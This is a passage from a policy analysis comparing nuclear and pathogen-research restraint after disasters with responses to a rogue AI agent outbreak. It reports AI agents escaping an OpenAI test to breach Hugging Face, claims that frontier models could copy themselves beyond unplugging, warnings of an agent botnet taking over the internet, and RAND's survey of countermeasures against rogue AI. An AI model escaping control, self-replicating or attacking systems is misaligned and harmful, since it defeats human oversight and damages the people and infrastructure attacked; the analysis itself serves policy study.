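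The same time lag helps explain a disagreement about the United States. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) find that Three Mile Island halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, whereas Makarin and colleagues show that the number of working reactors kept rising until Chernobyl. After 1979, utilities were still finishing plants they had already begun, so the turning point appears years later in a count of working reactors than in a count of new orders.

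Three Mile Island probably ended an American building program that was already failing. Chernobyl probably slowed construction in much of Europe, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

### Who wanted fewer reactors?

An accident has a longer effect if organized groups are ready to use it. American protesters had spent years fighting plants such as Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire. They had to learn the engineering and the law, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, so by 1979 they knew which faults to look for and how to challenge a license.

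The coal, oil and gas industries also stood to gain from a decline in nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues matched these industries' campaign donations with votes in the US Congress. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to support nuclear power. Afterward, they voted against it more often, mainly on close votes. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising also began to print more articles against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches, though they didn't talk more about public safety in general.

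Companies may have given more to politicians who were turning against nuclear power, so this evidence doesn't prove that money changed the votes. But it fits Qian's finding that nuclear construction slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which had both another fuel to burn and an industry that wanted to sell it.

### Why some countries kept building

France, Japan and South Korea had little fuel of their own, and reactors made them less dependent on imported oil and gas. Csereklyei finds that Chernobyl had no negative effect on construction in Japan, and that its negative effect in South Korea, India and China ended after 9 to 19 years. French construction fell, but this may be because France already had enough reactors. They supplied about two-thirds of its electricity by the mid-1980s.

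Countries that had already built reactors were also more likely to build more, because they had the trained staff, the suppliers and the power grid. State ownership probably helped, since a government can keep funding a plant through years of losses that would deter a private lender. Even Ukraine gets more than half its electricity from nuclear power, and the Kennan Institute observes that the countries nearest Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory. They may have had less choice, since a country with no other source of electricity can't easily close its plants, even if it fears another accident.

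### Nuclear weapons

Accidents at nuclear weapons plants did much less to slow production. In 1957 the cooling system failed at a store of radioactive waste near Kyshtym, in the Soviet Union, and the waste exploded. The accident rated six on the international seven-point scale for nuclear accidents, one level above Three Mile Island. But the site was military, so few people heard about the accident, and the Soviet Union kept making plutonium there. The country had roughly 40,000 warheads by 1986.

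Governments accepted risks from nuclear weapons that voters would not accept from power plants. In most of Europe, atmospheric nuclear tests exposed people to at least as much radiation as Chernobyl did, according to Csereklyei. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they continued to test underground and build bombs. Neither superpower wanted fewer weapons than the other.

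The arms race also helped to cause the Chernobyl accident. Soviet engineers had designed that type of reactor to produce both electricity and plutonium for weapons, which made it less safe. Military aims could compromise safety in the same way if an AI model were rushed into military service after an outbreak.

Chernobyl did affect one weapons plant, the N Reactor in Washington State, which made plutonium and resembled Chernobyl's reactors in some ways. The US government shut it down in January 1987 to improve its safety and never restarted it. By then the United States had more plutonium than it needed, so closing the reactor gave the Soviet Union no advantage.

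#### Gorbachev and the bomb

The accident also affected how the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, thought about nuclear war. On television on May 14, 1986, he said the accident had shown the abyss that would open if nuclear war broke out, and he extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing. In a 2006 article, he wrote that Chernobyl had made it much easier to imagine a nuclear explosion, and that a single SS-18 missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls.

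Gorbachev was looking back 20 years later and may have exaggerated the change, since he had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons three months before the accident. Discouragingly, the United States would not join the testing pause, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987. That December, Gorbachev and President Reagan signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, but both sides gave something up, and Chernobyl was at most one of several reasons. An outbreak might similarly persuade one leader to stop training stronger models, but the pause would be hard to maintain if a rival country kept training them.

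#### Two quick agreements

The Soviet government waited 36 hours to tell local residents about Chernobyl. Sweden detected the radiation and traced it to the Soviet Union before Moscow admitted the accident. In September 1986, five months after the accident, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other commits members to help one another in a radiological emergency.

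Neither convention limits what anyone can build, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. This is probably why Cold War rivals agreed so fast. A similar agreement on escaped AI agents looks achievable and would help other countries defend themselves. It would be harder to enforce, because agents on rented servers could hide where they came from, whereas the fallout could be traced using wind patterns.

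### How long did the restraint last?

Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, when it closed for reasons that had little to do with fear. Physics Today attributes the retirement of American plants in those years to cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand, among other things.

Its owner, Constellation, is now restarting the reactor as the Crane Clean Energy Center, to supply Microsoft's data centers. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* names Microsoft and Google as backers of the American restarts. The federal government lent Constellation $1 billion, and regulators finished their environmental review in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation had requested the remaining license changes and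 planned to deliver power in 2027.

Plants in Michigan and Iowa are also due to reopen, and federal loans for all three could reach $4.4 billion, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began to decommission it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the owners could make the plants safe but aren't spending enough to do it.

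Nuclear rules are changing too. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation. The commission also approved the country's first small modular reactor after a 14-month review. Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 in September for a law that prepares for new reactors but doesn't authorize any yet.

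The restraint lasted roughly 30 to 40 years in both countries. It weakened as demand for electricity rose and governments worried about energy security and the climate. In the United States, much of the new demand comes from AI.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Many of them stress the differences: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which policies would not transfer to AI. Four conditions helped hold back nuclear power, and AI meets them only in part.

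Utilities that gave up on reactors could burn coal or gas instead. The harm to health may have been enormous, because coal smoke kills people, but people still had electricity. Most businesses could also manage for a year or two with the AI models they already have. But defenders might need newer models if rogue agents were improving or if criminals had better ones.

The most important condition is whether stopping would give a country's rivals power over it, because this distinguishes the reactors that governments gave up from the nuclear weapons they kept. A country that stopped building reactors gave its rivals no obvious power over it, and Italy could even buy electricity from France. American officials believe that a pause in AI would let China catch up. As long as they believe this, AI is more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power.

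Opposition to AI is broad, as the September poll suggested, but less organized than opposition to nuclear power. Local opponents can protest at data centers and challenge their permits. But AI has no rich competitor that sells a substitute and would profit from a general slowdown, as nuclear power had in the coal industry. AI companies that have fallen behind might like limits on the leaders, but they would be unlikely to want the same limits on themselves.

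Nuclear regulators could inspect every plant, because the world has only about 440 reactors, and they are huge, take years to build and can't move. Training a frontier model also takes large sites, full of specialized chips that few companies can make, so several of the works Hatz reviews propose controlling the chips as governments control uranium, though chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Inspectors could stop the training of the next model but not find every copy of the one that escaped, which is a bigger problem and has no close parallel in nuclear power.

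The emergency at Three Mile Island ended within days, so Americans could argue about reactors as the danger receded. An AI outbreak could still be going on while Congress debated a pause, and each new attack would strengthen the case for better defenses. However, delays would restrain AI more effectively than they restrain nuclear power. A 14-month review is quick for a reactor, but an AI model held back that long would be obsolete by the time it was released.

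Governments could also treat civilian and military AI differently, as they did with nuclear technology. Companies would need licenses, while military laboratories would work in secret, with fewer inspectors and less public pressure to stop after an accident.

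## Did COVID-19 restrict or expand research on dangerous pathogens?

The origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 is still unproven, so people who want more research on dangerous pathogens and people who want less have both cited the pandemic to support their case. Each group got part of what it wanted. Governments put billions of dollars into vaccines, drugs and surveillance, and planned more high-security laboratories. The United States also stopped funding the riskiest experiments, but it didn't issue a formal ban until July 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began.

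### Why make a virus more dangerous?

A gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes happen constantly in nature, and few of the experiments that produce them are controversial. In the controversial ones, scientists alter a pathogen in ways that could help it spread, make it deadlier or help it evade the immune system.

The public argument started in 2011 with two H5N1 bird flu projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), H5N1 killed an estimated 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, compared with one estimate of 1.1 percent for COVID-19 in the United States. But H5N1 rarely spread between people. The researchers modified the virus so that it could spread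 through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans.

Defenders of this work argue that viruses will keep mutating whatever scientists do, and that scientists who already know which mutations are dangerous can recognize them in a sick chicken and start on a vaccine early. Critics answer that the strain made in the laboratory may never arise naturally, while an accident or theft could start the pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent. They would rather fund computer modeling, faster manufacturing and vaccines that work against many strains.

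Congressional auditors interviewed eight specialists for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said research on dangerous pathogens had advanced knowledge of them, and seven said it posed safety and security risks. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. The auditors chose some of the eight to represent a range of views, so the even split doesn't show what most scientists think.

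### Limits before the pandemic

The United States first restricted this research even though no pandemic had resulted from it. In October 2014, after the bird flu experiments and unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. The pause affected 18 projects and contracts, and officials later exempted seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

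In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review system. Officials at the health department would weigh the risks and benefits of a proposed experiment before deciding whether to fund it. No other department set up such a review.

One disputed case shows how much depended on the definitions. The EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit, used a 2014 NIH grant to support work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins of eight other coronaviruses (a virus uses its spikes to attach to cells), and the altered viruses could infect human cells. NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the later review applied. Defenders of that decision point out that the original virus could infect human cells too. After 2020, many more people cared about what research the rules had allowed, though this experiment doesn't show where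 the pandemic came from.

So when COVID-19 appeared, the United States had already relaxed its strictest limit, about two years earlier.

### Six years to a ban

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a new policy that merged two older review systems and gave research institutions a year to prepare. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it, but it never came into force. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

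The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), accused the Biden administration of recklessness for allowing dangerous experiments with too little oversight and for funding research in China. It also told agencies to suspend federally funded experiments of this kind until the new policy was ready. Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute. Tuberculosis is an odd target for a measure against pandemics because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

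The replacement policy, dated July 20, 2026, arrived more than ten months late (United States Government, 2026). It prohibits federal funding for experiments that are likely to have any of seven results and could seriously harm society. The seven include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project might produce such a result, a new independent board must review it first. Scientists who find that their work now falls under the prohibition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to report it can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

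In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy counts as restraint because it can stop an experiment, but it bans only the spending of federal money, so a company that pays for its own experiments can continue. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law. In his order, Trump had asked for a plan for privately funded research within 180 days, but the policy leaves the matter to a working group.

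The ban also allows some preparation. It doesn't forbid developing vaccines and other medical defenses, and the board can speed up its review in a declared health emergency or when a project is critical to national security. Scientists may still design new pathogens on a computer, unless the work involves a country or institution on a list of concern.

Scientists criticized the policy for different reasons. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought its wording was so uncertain that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, 虎嗅网 reported. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believed it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

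Officials planned to implement the policy in mid-November 2026, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. Under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, research that NIH has flagged as possibly dangerous stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements. In August, NIH (2026) also proposed extending its laboratory safety rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work.

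### More money and more laboratories

Spending on defenses began much sooner. In 2021 the Biden administration announced about $3 billion for antiviral drugs and $1.7 billion for sequencing virus samples to track new variants. In 2023 it added Project NextGen, a $5 billion program for better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. This large biodefense buildup should not count as an expansion of dangerous research, because a company can test a vaccine against a virus that is already circulating without making the virus more dangerous.

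The buildup wasn't permanent either. In August 2025 the Trump administration's health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The administration had cut back both the riskiest experiments and part of the defense against pandemics within a few months.

Laboratory construction is a better sign that work with dangerous pathogens was growing. Laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest, handle viruses such as Ebola that often have no effective treatment. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 59 of these laboratories in 2021 and 69 at the start of 2023, including laboratories that were planned or under construction. Of the 69, 51 were operating. Nine countries had announced 12 new laboratories since the start of the pandemic, and five of those countries would be getting their first.

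The report calls this a building boom triggered by COVID-19, but the number of laboratories had been rising since the anthrax letters of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003. The Japan Times (2023) compared the 69 laboratories with 25 about a decade earlier. That comparison probably overstates the growth, because the 69 include 18 that weren't yet working, and the two counts may have used different definitions.

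More laboratories don't necessarily mean more gain-of-function research. More than 60 percent of level 4 laboratories are government public health institutions, many of which diagnose patients or develop treatments. A country that moves existing work into a better laboratory may also make that work safer. And scientists have done some of the most controversial experiments, including ones that made viruses more transmissible, at a lower level called BSL3+. The King's College team found 57 laboratories that described themselves as BSL3+, but no international guidance on what the "plus" requires.

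Oversight grew more slowly than laboratory construction. Only one of the 27 countries that had or planned a level 4 laboratory had a comprehensive law on research that could be misused. In the United States, GAO had repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but the government had not acted on this as of December 2025.

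### A virus hunt that never began

In October 2021, Washington State University (WSU, 2021) announced that it would lead DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million program funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to find unknown viruses before they reached people. The program would train scientists in partner countries and collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, according to the Lewiston Tribune (2023). It followed PREDICT, a decade-long USAID program.

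Searching for natural viruses carries some of the same risks as enhancing them. A field worker can catch a bat virus that would otherwise never have infected a human, and a sample can escape from the laboratory that studies it. In December 2021, two months after the launch, two biosecurity officials in the Biden White House privately advised USAID's administrator, Samantha Power, to shut the program down. Power promised a review. In July 2023, the agency quietly told Senate aides from both parties that the program was ending. An investigation by BMJ Group revealed this in September.

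Republicans had pressed for the same result. Senator Jim Risch claimed in a statement reproduced by Vote Smart that he had held up all of the program's funding because the risks far outweighed the benefits. According to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*, USAID had allocated about 10 percent of the money by the end and approved no fieldwork. Tom Kawula, who directed the university's global health school, said the program had become entangled in politics.

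DEEP VZN lasted less than two years, whereas the ban on gain-of-function funding took more than six years. Officials could end a single government-funded program without defining dangerous research or asking thousands of scientists to check their work against a definition. They also ended it without settling where COVID-19 came from, because the White House officials needed only to believe that the program might start another pandemic.

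### One pandemic, two explanations

If the virus passed from an animal to a person with no laboratory involved, the pandemic seems to show that the world needs to know more about animal viruses and how they adapt to humans, which favors programs like DEEP VZN. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, the pandemic seems to show that this kind of research can kill millions of people, which favors bans and inspections.

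American politicians split largely by party over these explanations. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident. The Democratic minority concluded in its own report that both a natural origin and an accident remained plausible. Specialists hadn't settled the question either. One of the eight GAO interviewed thought gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", but none of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research.

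The origin of COVID-19 matters less for policy than this argument suggests. Wherever it came from, the next pandemic could start on a farm or with the escape of an enhanced flu virus, which Lipsitch was warning about in 2012. Doctors would still need vaccines, and COVID-19 has shown how much harm a pandemic can do. Proof of a laboratory accident also would not settle the argument over gain-of-function research, because a scientist can be infected in a laboratory by a virus that nobody has altered.

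But the origin determines whom to blame, and politicians find it easier to campaign against a culprit than a risk. On July 29, 2026, the day after NIH announced the new ban, a Republican-led Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who had directed NIH's infectious disease institute during the pandemic. He declined to answer dozens of questions, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

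Both parties have supported limits on risky research. Democratic administrations imposed the 2014 pause and wrote the 2024 policy, and Biden's officials turned against DEEP VZN. The parties disagreed more about who had been at fault. Still, the strictest limit depended on a change of president, and another president could replace it as Trump replaced the 2024 policy. In 2025, senators introduced the Risky Research Review Act, which would set up a review board by law and so make it harder to undo.

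### If nobody agrees what caused an AI outbreak

During an outbreak, investigators might not be able to tell whether the rogue agents escaped from an American company's test or a foreign government released them. An accident at home would strengthen the case for restraint, while a foreign attack would strengthen the case for a buildup. Without an answer, supporters of each policy could keep assuming the cause that suits them, as both sides of the debate over pathogen research did after COVID-19.

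The pandemic suggests that governments would fund defense first, because defense is useful whichever explanation of the outbreak is true. Binding limits would probably have to wait until people who blamed the AI companies were in power. A delay like the one after COVID-19 would make those limits nearly useless because AI changes so quickly that ChatGPT didn't exist six years before the Hugging Face attack.

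Investigators might be able to trace the source of an AI outbreak more easily than that of a virus. OpenAI identified its own agents within days, partly because they ran on its servers. Investigators who captured a copy of a rogue AI could compare it with known models. The comparison would reveal less if the model were open-weight, and it wouldn't show whether somebody had released the agents on purpose.

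In other ways, AI looks harder to restrain than pathogen research. The US government could stop many pathogen experiments by refusing to fund them, but private investors fund frontier models, so the government would need a new law or some other leverage. The 2014 pause affected 18 projects, and the 2025 suspension affected 40. Few people outside the laboratories noticed an immediate loss, and hardly anyone argued that a rival country would gain power by making deadlier flu viruses. A pause in AI training would affect some of the world's largest companies, and American officials believe it would help China.

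The biggest difference between COVID-19 and a rogue AI outbreak is in the defenses. After COVID-19, a government could pay for vaccines while banning experiments that made viruses more dangerous, because most vaccine work doesn't require those experiments. But a government that built a more capable AI to hunt rogue agents might be creating another model that could escape.

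## Does stopping rogue AI agents require the most capable AI?

If only the most capable AI could stop rogue agents, each outbreak would give a government a strong reason to train more capable models. If existing models and ordinary security work were enough, a government could fight the agents and restrain AI development at the same time.

Most of the work of stopping a small outbreak probably doesn't require frontier AI. Frontier AI is most useful for finding flaws that nobody knows about yet. Even the best AI might fail to stop an outbreak that had already spread around the world.

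### What defenders would have to do

Defenders first have to notice the agents. A language model helped Hugging Face notice them in July 2026 by picking out suspicious signals from security data, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). People may have been the slower part of the system. The agents moved through the company's networks over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. At OpenAI, staff let the test continue after a monitoring tool flagged the agents, and a more capable detector would not have changed their decision.

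The security team also used AI to trace what the attacking agents had done, because the log of the attack was too long for people to read quickly. The team's own agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. The team had first tried commercial frontier models (Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*), but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the switch attracted even more attention than the breach.

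Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is good evidence that an open-weight model can do serious defensive work during a real attack. But it wasn't a controlled comparison. Filters kept Claude from analyzing the logs, so Hugging Face couldn't tell whether Claude would have found more. GLM-5.2 also didn't identify the culprit. OpenAI did, but it had the advantage of running the agents on its own servers.

In an outbreak, defenders would also have to cut off the agents' computing power. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks frontier models are especially vulnerable to this. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his view that Anthropic's most capable models have no chance of copying themselves out and running in the wild, because they need machines that are practically supercomputers and are found almost only in data centers.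 But Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News he expects a frontier model to copy itself to thousands of other computers, so that people could not unplug it.

Tait is probably right about ordinary computers, but agents might still get into data centers as paying customers or with stolen passwords, and smaller models need less computing power. If Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, agents built on a similar model could run on rented hardware of the same kind. To remove them, a cloud company would have to spot suspicious customers, check who they were and close their accounts. Banks would do much the same with accounts holding the agents' money. AI can help identify the accounts, but a court order or a phone call to the right data center may matter more than which model is used.

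Removing the copies is fairly ordinary work when the owner of an infected machine cooperates. Hugging Face fixed the two flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But an outbreak could involve thousands of owners, some of whom would not notice the agents or respond when contacted.

#### Are ordinary controls enough?

Several security experts think established methods can largely control AI agents. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and watch for unusual behavior, though doing so sacrifices some capability and speed. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne takes the escapes seriously but complains that people are using cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about doom.

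Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement.

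A government should want answers to Martin's questions before it pays for a new model to fight such a swarm. But the events of 2026 only partly support the experts. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's main database through ordinary misconfigurations, which careful engineers could have found without frontier AI. However, companies with plenty of skilled engineers still made these mistakes, so established controls may be good enough even though the people responsible for them don't apply them reliably.

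### Finding flaws before the agents do

The case for frontier AI is strongest when defenders have to find and patch unknown flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld from the public, so that they could secure their own software. This program, Project Glasswing, gives defenders a head start over attackers who don't yet have a model as good. A country that stopped training stronger models might lose that head start as soon as a rival trained one.

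The evidence that Mythos helped defenders so much is mixed. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into working attacks. It was less clear that Mythos had brought a practical gain in finding flaws. Defenders can use a working attack to prove that a flaw needs fixing urgently, but attackers benefit more directly. Epoch AI's findings are therefore better evidence that a frontier model is dangerous in the wrong hands than that defenders need one.

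Speed is a more convincing reason for defenders to use some kind of AI. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's agents took hours to carry out an attack that would have taken a skilled person weeks. Defenders who read logs by hand will fall behind attackers like that. But Hugging Face cut its own work from days to hours with a model that anyone can download.

A patch also doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it. Hospitals and small firms may already have more updates than they can handle, and a better model could add more. A published patch can even help attackers by revealing the flaw, as it did for the hacking system that Google's researchers found. If frontier AI sped up the writing of patches but not their installation, rogue agents might have more targets for a while.

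### The weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them. Agents that could break it might steal passwords or pass off their own code as a trusted update, so the discovery is a useful test of what defenders need.

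Researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to the joint statement Anthropic (2026) published. The companies told the US government about them, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

Fixing the problem that frontier AI found doesn't require frontier AI. The remedy is to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which specialists designed to resist future quantum computers. Standards for it already exist, and they rest on different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA asked operators of national security systems to list the algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. NIST (2026) told organizations to start with their riskiest and most critical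 systems. Segal, in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, describes the work as taking inventories and replacing hardware and software, and suspects that many operators have put it off because it is expensive and disruptive.

The changeover is also slow. Earlier in 2026 an executive order moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own changeovers to take several more years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Segal expects small firms with critical data on their own networks to struggle. A more capable model might help them find old cryptography in their software, but they would still have to pay for new equipment.

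Defenders may still need frontier AI to find out whether the new standards are safe. On November 30 Anthropic had published separate research in which its models found a theoretical attack on two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that people were confusing this research with the undisclosed weaknesses. The attack isn't practical, and NIST remains confident in the standards, but Otto reports that Anthropic has become somewhat less confident that their mathematics will hold up in the long run. Cryptographers trust a method after many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If frontier models are now among the best at finding attacks, defenders will want to test the standards with those models first.

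This is an argument for testing cryptography with the best models available, and some people would extend it to training better ones. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a strong objection to a pause that only American companies observe, but a weaker one if rivals pause too. The companies found the weaknesses in recent months, while replacing the cryptography will take years, so each new generation of models could expose old systems faster than their owners can replace them. A shared pause would give the owners more time to do so.

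American officials, however, used the discovery to promote the country's lead in AI, even though they were asking people to replace old equipment. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal cyber offices wrote that American leadership in AI was essential to the security of the country's digital infrastructure. Three days later Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, called cooperation between the government and the AI companies essential to America's "commercial leadership and our national security", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*. Officials might well promote American AI in the same way after an outbreak, even if most of the cleanup were routine.

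If a government said after an outbreak that only a secret new model could stop the agents, few independent experts would have enough information to check. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details of the weaknesses have had to promise secrecy, and academic cryptographers have mostly stayed quiet.

### An outbreak across the whole internet

Closing accounts and rebuilding machines might not be enough to stop agents that had already spread around the world and threatened people on a large scale. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three countermeasures for that case that the United States could conceivably attempt alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown and specialized AI. Vermeer found serious problems with all three.

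#### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can create damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. The pulse exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or about 15 million square kilometers, would take around 150.

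Even a nuclear electromagnetic pulse might not stop the agents. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may be well shielded. Nobody could know the real effect without setting off a weapon. The pulse could also cripple the power grid, which people would need to survive and to fight any remaining agents. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

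#### Shutting down the internet

The internet has no off switch, so Vermeer looked at three ways to shut it down. In one, the US government could try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that direct data. It would have to control nearly all of these operators at once, and most are probably outside the United States.

The domain name system looks like an easier target. It translates website names into numerical addresses, and 12 organizations run its root servers. Nine are based in the US, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. A capable agent could also use the numerical addresses directly.

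Cutting physical connections would be harder for the agents to get around, but also much harder to do. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, along with hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A shutdown by any of these methods would only contain the agents. People would still have to find and delete them, and would have to organize that work without the internet while banks, emergency services and factories were also struggling.

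#### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer considers specialized AI more likely to work, but highly speculative. One version, digital vermin, would spread to the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needs. The vermin would have to keep modifying themselves to survive the rogue AI's counterattacks. The other version, a hunter/killer AI, would follow the rogue AI from machine to machine and delete it.

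An AI that hunts rogue AIs would have to break into computers, beat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that it may not be able to do both of the last two, because the limits that keep it under control could make it too weak to win. But its operators could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to find its own computing power, and Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits. By the same reasoning, the extra computing power might make up for a somewhat less capable model, in which case a government would get more from reserving data centers for an emergency than from training a new model.

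Vermeer's doubts concern only the most catastrophic outbreaks, and the paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center or isolating part of a network. Such measures would make up much of the response to a smaller outbreak, and they don't need frontier AI. They would also work better if governments agreed on them beforehand, as Vermeer recommends.

Vermeer's main conclusion is that prevention matters most, since no known remedy is reliable. He mentions several approaches to prevention, including shutting down AI development, safety research and using other AI systems as guardrails, but does not say which is best. The paper therefore gives governments at least as much reason to restrain AI as to build up defensive AI.

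### Limiting the damage

Defenders can also reduce the harm rogue agents do while still at large. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. Jackson draws on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave people little time to react. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, only one in five had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

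Jackson makes a case for resilience that could appeal even to a government that mainly wants to beat its rivals. Jackson argues that a country's long-run position depends on how much of AI's benefit is left after the damage from accidents. A country that builds the most advanced AI first could therefore fall behind one that adopts it later but handles accidents better. This argument would let a president respond to an outbreak by protecting hospitals and power companies and still claim to be competing.

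Much of this protection works whatever model the attacker uses. A hospital with paper backups doesn't need a smarter AI than the one that shut down its computers to keep running. But resilience does not remove the agents, which can attack again. Resilience would also help much less if the agents could do irreversible damage.

RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller propose a similar national strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, without trying to win the race or slow it. But their strategy also includes ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military forces, and a defense department could turn that part into a buildup.

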